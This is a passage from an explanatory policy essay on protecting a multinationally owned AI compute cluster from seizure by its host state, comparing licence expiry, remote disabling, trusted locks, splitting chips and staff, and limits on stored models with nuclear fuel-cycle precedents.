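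A limit based only on clock cycles would leave a larger loophole, because a chip uses none of its allowance while it is switched off. A seizer could run one copy of LongCat on 32 chips for a day, move it to another 32 the next day, and so on. With full allowances on 100,000 chips, one copy could run for more than eight years. Each licence therefore also needs an expiry date, and each chip needs a clock that the seizer cannot reset. The firmware design compares several clocks inside the chip, which might help to detect tampering.

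The three months are an assumption, since nobody seems to have published a test of how long a government would need to defeat such a lock. A host could practise on similar chips before the seizure. If it found a software flaw, it might be able to unlock the whole cluster almost at once. A method that required physical work on every chip would be slower. At two hours a chip, 100 teams working around the clock would need 83 days to unlock 100,000 chips, but one team could unlock the 32 needed for a single copy in less than three days.

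The licence length also determines how long an honest operator can work without contact with the other owners. An hourly licence would give a seizer much less time than a daily one, but it would also let a two-hour network failure stop the cluster. Petrie and colleagues suggest a related requirement that chips install a firmware update every three months or stop working. Three months might be short enough to keep security up to date, but it would give a seizer far too much time. The owners could adjust the interval, but they would have to shorten it before a seizure.

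The 2024 design was meant to be ready within a year, ideally as a firmware update for chips already sold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) judges that licensing built into tamper-protected hardware would be harder to defeat but take longer to develop. There seems to be no public record of a frontier cluster that depends on licences from several governments. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes proposals for states to hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, but assumes for its own analysis that they would have no such power.

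### Switching the cluster off remotely

Remote disabling lets the owners stop the cluster by sending it a command. This can work faster than a daily licence, because they can act within minutes of an alarm. But the command will not arrive if the seizer has disconnected the network. A licence would still stop the cluster in that case, because it could not be renewed and would expire. The owners could use both, with the command covering the first hours and the licence as a backup.

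A temporary stop would leave the seizer with working chips but no permission to use them. A permanent one, such as blowing the chips' fuses, would force the seizer to replace them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the seizer might be unable to buy new chips at all. But a hacker or hostile government that obtained the command to disable the chips permanently could destroy $3 billion worth of them without entering the building.

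For this reason, Petrie and colleagues would keep the circuit that erases secrets or ruins the chip separate from the guarantee processor, so that only physical tampering could trigger it, not a remote command. A false command then couldn't destroy the cluster, but the circuit would also do nothing if a seizer left the enclosures closed and used the machines as they were. The owners would still need licences or reversible commands.

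ASML can reportedly disable its machines remotely, which suggests that remote disabling is possible for expensive industrial equipment. This is weak evidence that remote disabling would work against a government with its own engineers and months to prepare. ASML also designed its machines and employs specialists who maintain them, whereas the other owners of a cluster might know less about it than the host does.

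### Building a lock that every owner trusts

The host may be able to influence the design of the lock. If the United States hosted a cluster of Nvidia chips, the other owners would be asking an American company to make a lock that could stop the American government, and they would have reason to worry about a backdoor. Aarne and Petrie note that people have suspected America's National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two encryption standards.

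One remedy is to use two guarantee processors from rival groups of countries. Both would run the same instructions, and the device would lock if their outputs did not match. A hidden flaw in one would be useless unless the other had it as well. Aarne and Petrie also suggest nesting several enclosures, each from a different group. They think it could be acceptable for the extra equipment to raise the security cost from, say, 5 percent of the cost of a chip to 10 percent. For a cluster with $3 billion of chips, that would be a rise from $150 million to $300 million.

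Inspectors could also take finished devices apart. If they examined one device in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. But if a host planted only 32, enough to run one copy of LongCat, the chance would fall to 3 percent. Aarne and Petrie therefore combine sampling with other measures, such as supervision inside the factories and random allocation of devices to customers, which would make it hard for a host to obtain the compromised ones.

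Existing security chips would be quicker to adopt, but they were mostly designed to protect against commercial risks. Aarne and Petrie consider open-source projects such as OpenTitan a better starting point because outsiders can examine the designs. They expect enclosures to need more new work than software, because engineers have no equally established way to prove that a physical barrier is secure.

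### Spreading chips, weights and staff

The owners could also divide the chips so that no country has everything it needs. If they split 100,000 H100s equally among five countries, a host could seize only 20,000. With those, a GPT-4-sized training run would take about 30 days instead of 6, and a Grok 4-sized run about two years instead of five months. The other owners would still have 80,000 chips, which they could use to find and repair weaknesses in their own computer networks.

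Dividing the chips would do little to delay someone who only wanted to run a finished model, because the 20,000 chips could still run about 620 copies of LongCat. Storing the weights abroad would help more, provided the cluster was idle when somebody seized it. Loading LongCat over a connection of 100 gigabits a second takes two minutes, so the owners could send the weights when a job began and erase them when it ended. But a host could wait for a job to start before seizing the cluster, and an inspector could not prove that the host had erased every copy.

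Staff in other countries could run the cluster remotely, so a host that seized it would lack the experienced administrators and could not take them hostage. This might delay misuse by days, or by much longer for a large training run. But someone has to replace broken machines in person, and local workers would gradually learn how the site operates.

Dalnoki-Veress describes a Princeton University proposal to store Iran's advanced centrifuges in pieces, possibly in a third country. Assembling and balancing them would add at least six months to a breakout. This approach suits chips less well, because a cluster is useful only when its chips are installed. The owners could keep spare chips abroad, but that would not slow someone who seized the cluster and needed only the installed chips.

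*Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Glaser 2009) describes a German proposal that relied more on legal separation. A country would donate land for an enrichment plant and grant the IAEA sovereign rights over it. Other states would own the plant, with no majority owner, and a foreign supplier would provide centrifuges whose workings remained hidden. The host would preferably have no enrichment capability of its own. Glaser thinks hiding the technology is practical but considers the proposal as a whole among the less realistic ones. The host's army could still enter the plant, though the state might lack the expertise to run it. An AI cluster could gain similar protection if its host had no large AI industry, but Belfield proposes the opposite kind of host.

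Spreading a facility across several sites also creates more places where its secrets can be stolen. *Rethinking Multinational Consortia* (Pollack, 2011) calls Urenco a disaster for non-proliferation because its centrifuge technology reached Pakistan, Iran, North Korea and other countries. Keeping the same model at several sites would create the same problem. If each of five sites had an independent 2 percent chance of a theft every year, the chance of at least one theft in a given year would be nearly 10 percent.

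### Keeping less on the site

The owners of a cluster could limit which models are kept there, much as the 2015 Iran deal limited how much enriched uranium Iran could keep. If the site held no dangerous model and the seizer could not get one elsewhere, the seizer would have to train one, which would take 5 to 11 months on 100,000 H100s for a model the size of Grok 4. This limit would give the owners more time than any other measure that doesn't depend on a new kind of lock, and they could start today by agreeing on what the host may store.

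This limit works poorly at a site that trains frontier models. Near the end of a run, the cluster holds an almost finished model, which might already be dangerous. With 90 percent of a Grok 4-sized run complete, the remaining work would take about two weeks. The owners could schedule extra guards and monitoring for this period, or move the last stage of training to another country, but a host could seize the cluster just before the move.

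A storage limit keeps the seizer from getting the owners' best model. But the seizer could still download a capable model that someone else had published, perhaps only months behind the best, and use the empty cluster to run many copies of it.

Limiting the size of the site would slow training and reduce the number of copies the seizer could run. The nuclear equivalent is a cap on enrichment capacity. But the owners would also wait longer for the models they were paying for.

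Each measure leaves the seizer short of something different:

| Measure | What the seizer lacks | Time it might add | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split keys and protected memory | Readable weights | No practical limit for a stored model; for a running one, as long as it takes to defeat one device | Key splitting works; protection against a hostile host is unproven |
| 24-hour licences | Permission to keep using the chips | As long as it takes to defeat the lock, after up to one day of use | Published designs; no known shared frontier cluster uses them |
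| Permanent remote disabling | Working chips | Months, if the command arrives | Reported for chip-making machines, but apparently not for shared AI clusters |
| Staff abroad | Experienced administrators | Days for running a model, longer for training | Possible with existing tools |
| Five equal sites in different countries | Four-fifths of the chips | Almost none for running one copy; about five times as long for training | Technically possible, but expensive |
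| No dangerous models on site | A finished model | 5–11 months for a Grok 4-sized model on 100,000 H100s | Possible now, except during training |

The times cannot simply be added together, because a seizer could work on the licence and the encryption at once, and one flaw in the guarantee processor might defeat both. Measures that fail for different reasons protect better. For example, a flaw in the chips would not help a seizer find weights that the owners never stored on the site.

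### The price of being able to stop one another

Any power to stop a seizer can also be misused against an honest partner. The owners who issue licences could withhold them during a trade dispute, or demand that the host support their foreign policy in return. Requiring several owners to agree would reduce this risk, as it would for votes on a shutdown. But a licence needs repeated approval, so the cluster could stop because the owners failed to reach a decision.

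Iran's experience with Eurodif, a European enrichment company, shows why states worry about losing access to something they have paid for. According to The Washington Institute, Iran invested more than $1 billion in return for a tenth of the company's enriched uranium but never received any. After long court battles, France agreed to repay the money, which Iran did not receive until 1991. Iranian officials still cite the case as a reason not to depend on foreign suppliers.

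As a partial answer, Petrie and colleagues suggest a set of workloads that nobody could ever forbid. The host could then continue ordinary work such as hospital research even if the other owners refused to renew its licences. But anyone who seized the cluster would keep those rights too. Suppose the owners always allowed jobs on up to 16 chips, because LongCat needs at least 20 at one byte per weight. The seizer could store each weight in half a byte, which would cut the minimum to 10 chips, and run the model within the limit.

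Mistakes would be expensive even if no one abused the system. If chips costing $3 billion last four years, each day of downtime wastes about $2 million of their value, before counting salaries or delayed work. A 1 percent annual chance of a faulty update permanently disabling every chip would add an expected cost of $30 million a year. An enemy could also cut the cluster's outside connections in wartime and wait for the licences to expire. This would especially worry the host if its army used the cluster.

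The greatest obstacle may be that the host refuses these conditions. Arms Control Wonk doubted that Iran would accept the Forden–Thomson plan. Thomson and Forden expected Iranians who wanted a large nuclear arsenal to prefer no deal. The conditions may therefore deter the governments most likely to seize a facility from hosting one. But a government can also have honest reasons to refuse, such as Iran's experience with Eurodif or a fear that it couldn't run essential services in a crisis.

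The United States, the host in Belfield's proposal, would have little reason to let its allies stop machines it could probably afford to build without them. A smaller host that needed foreign chips and money would be easier to persuade. The other owners would have the most bargaining power before they paid for the cluster and delivered the chips, and would lose most of it once the host had a working site it could run alone.
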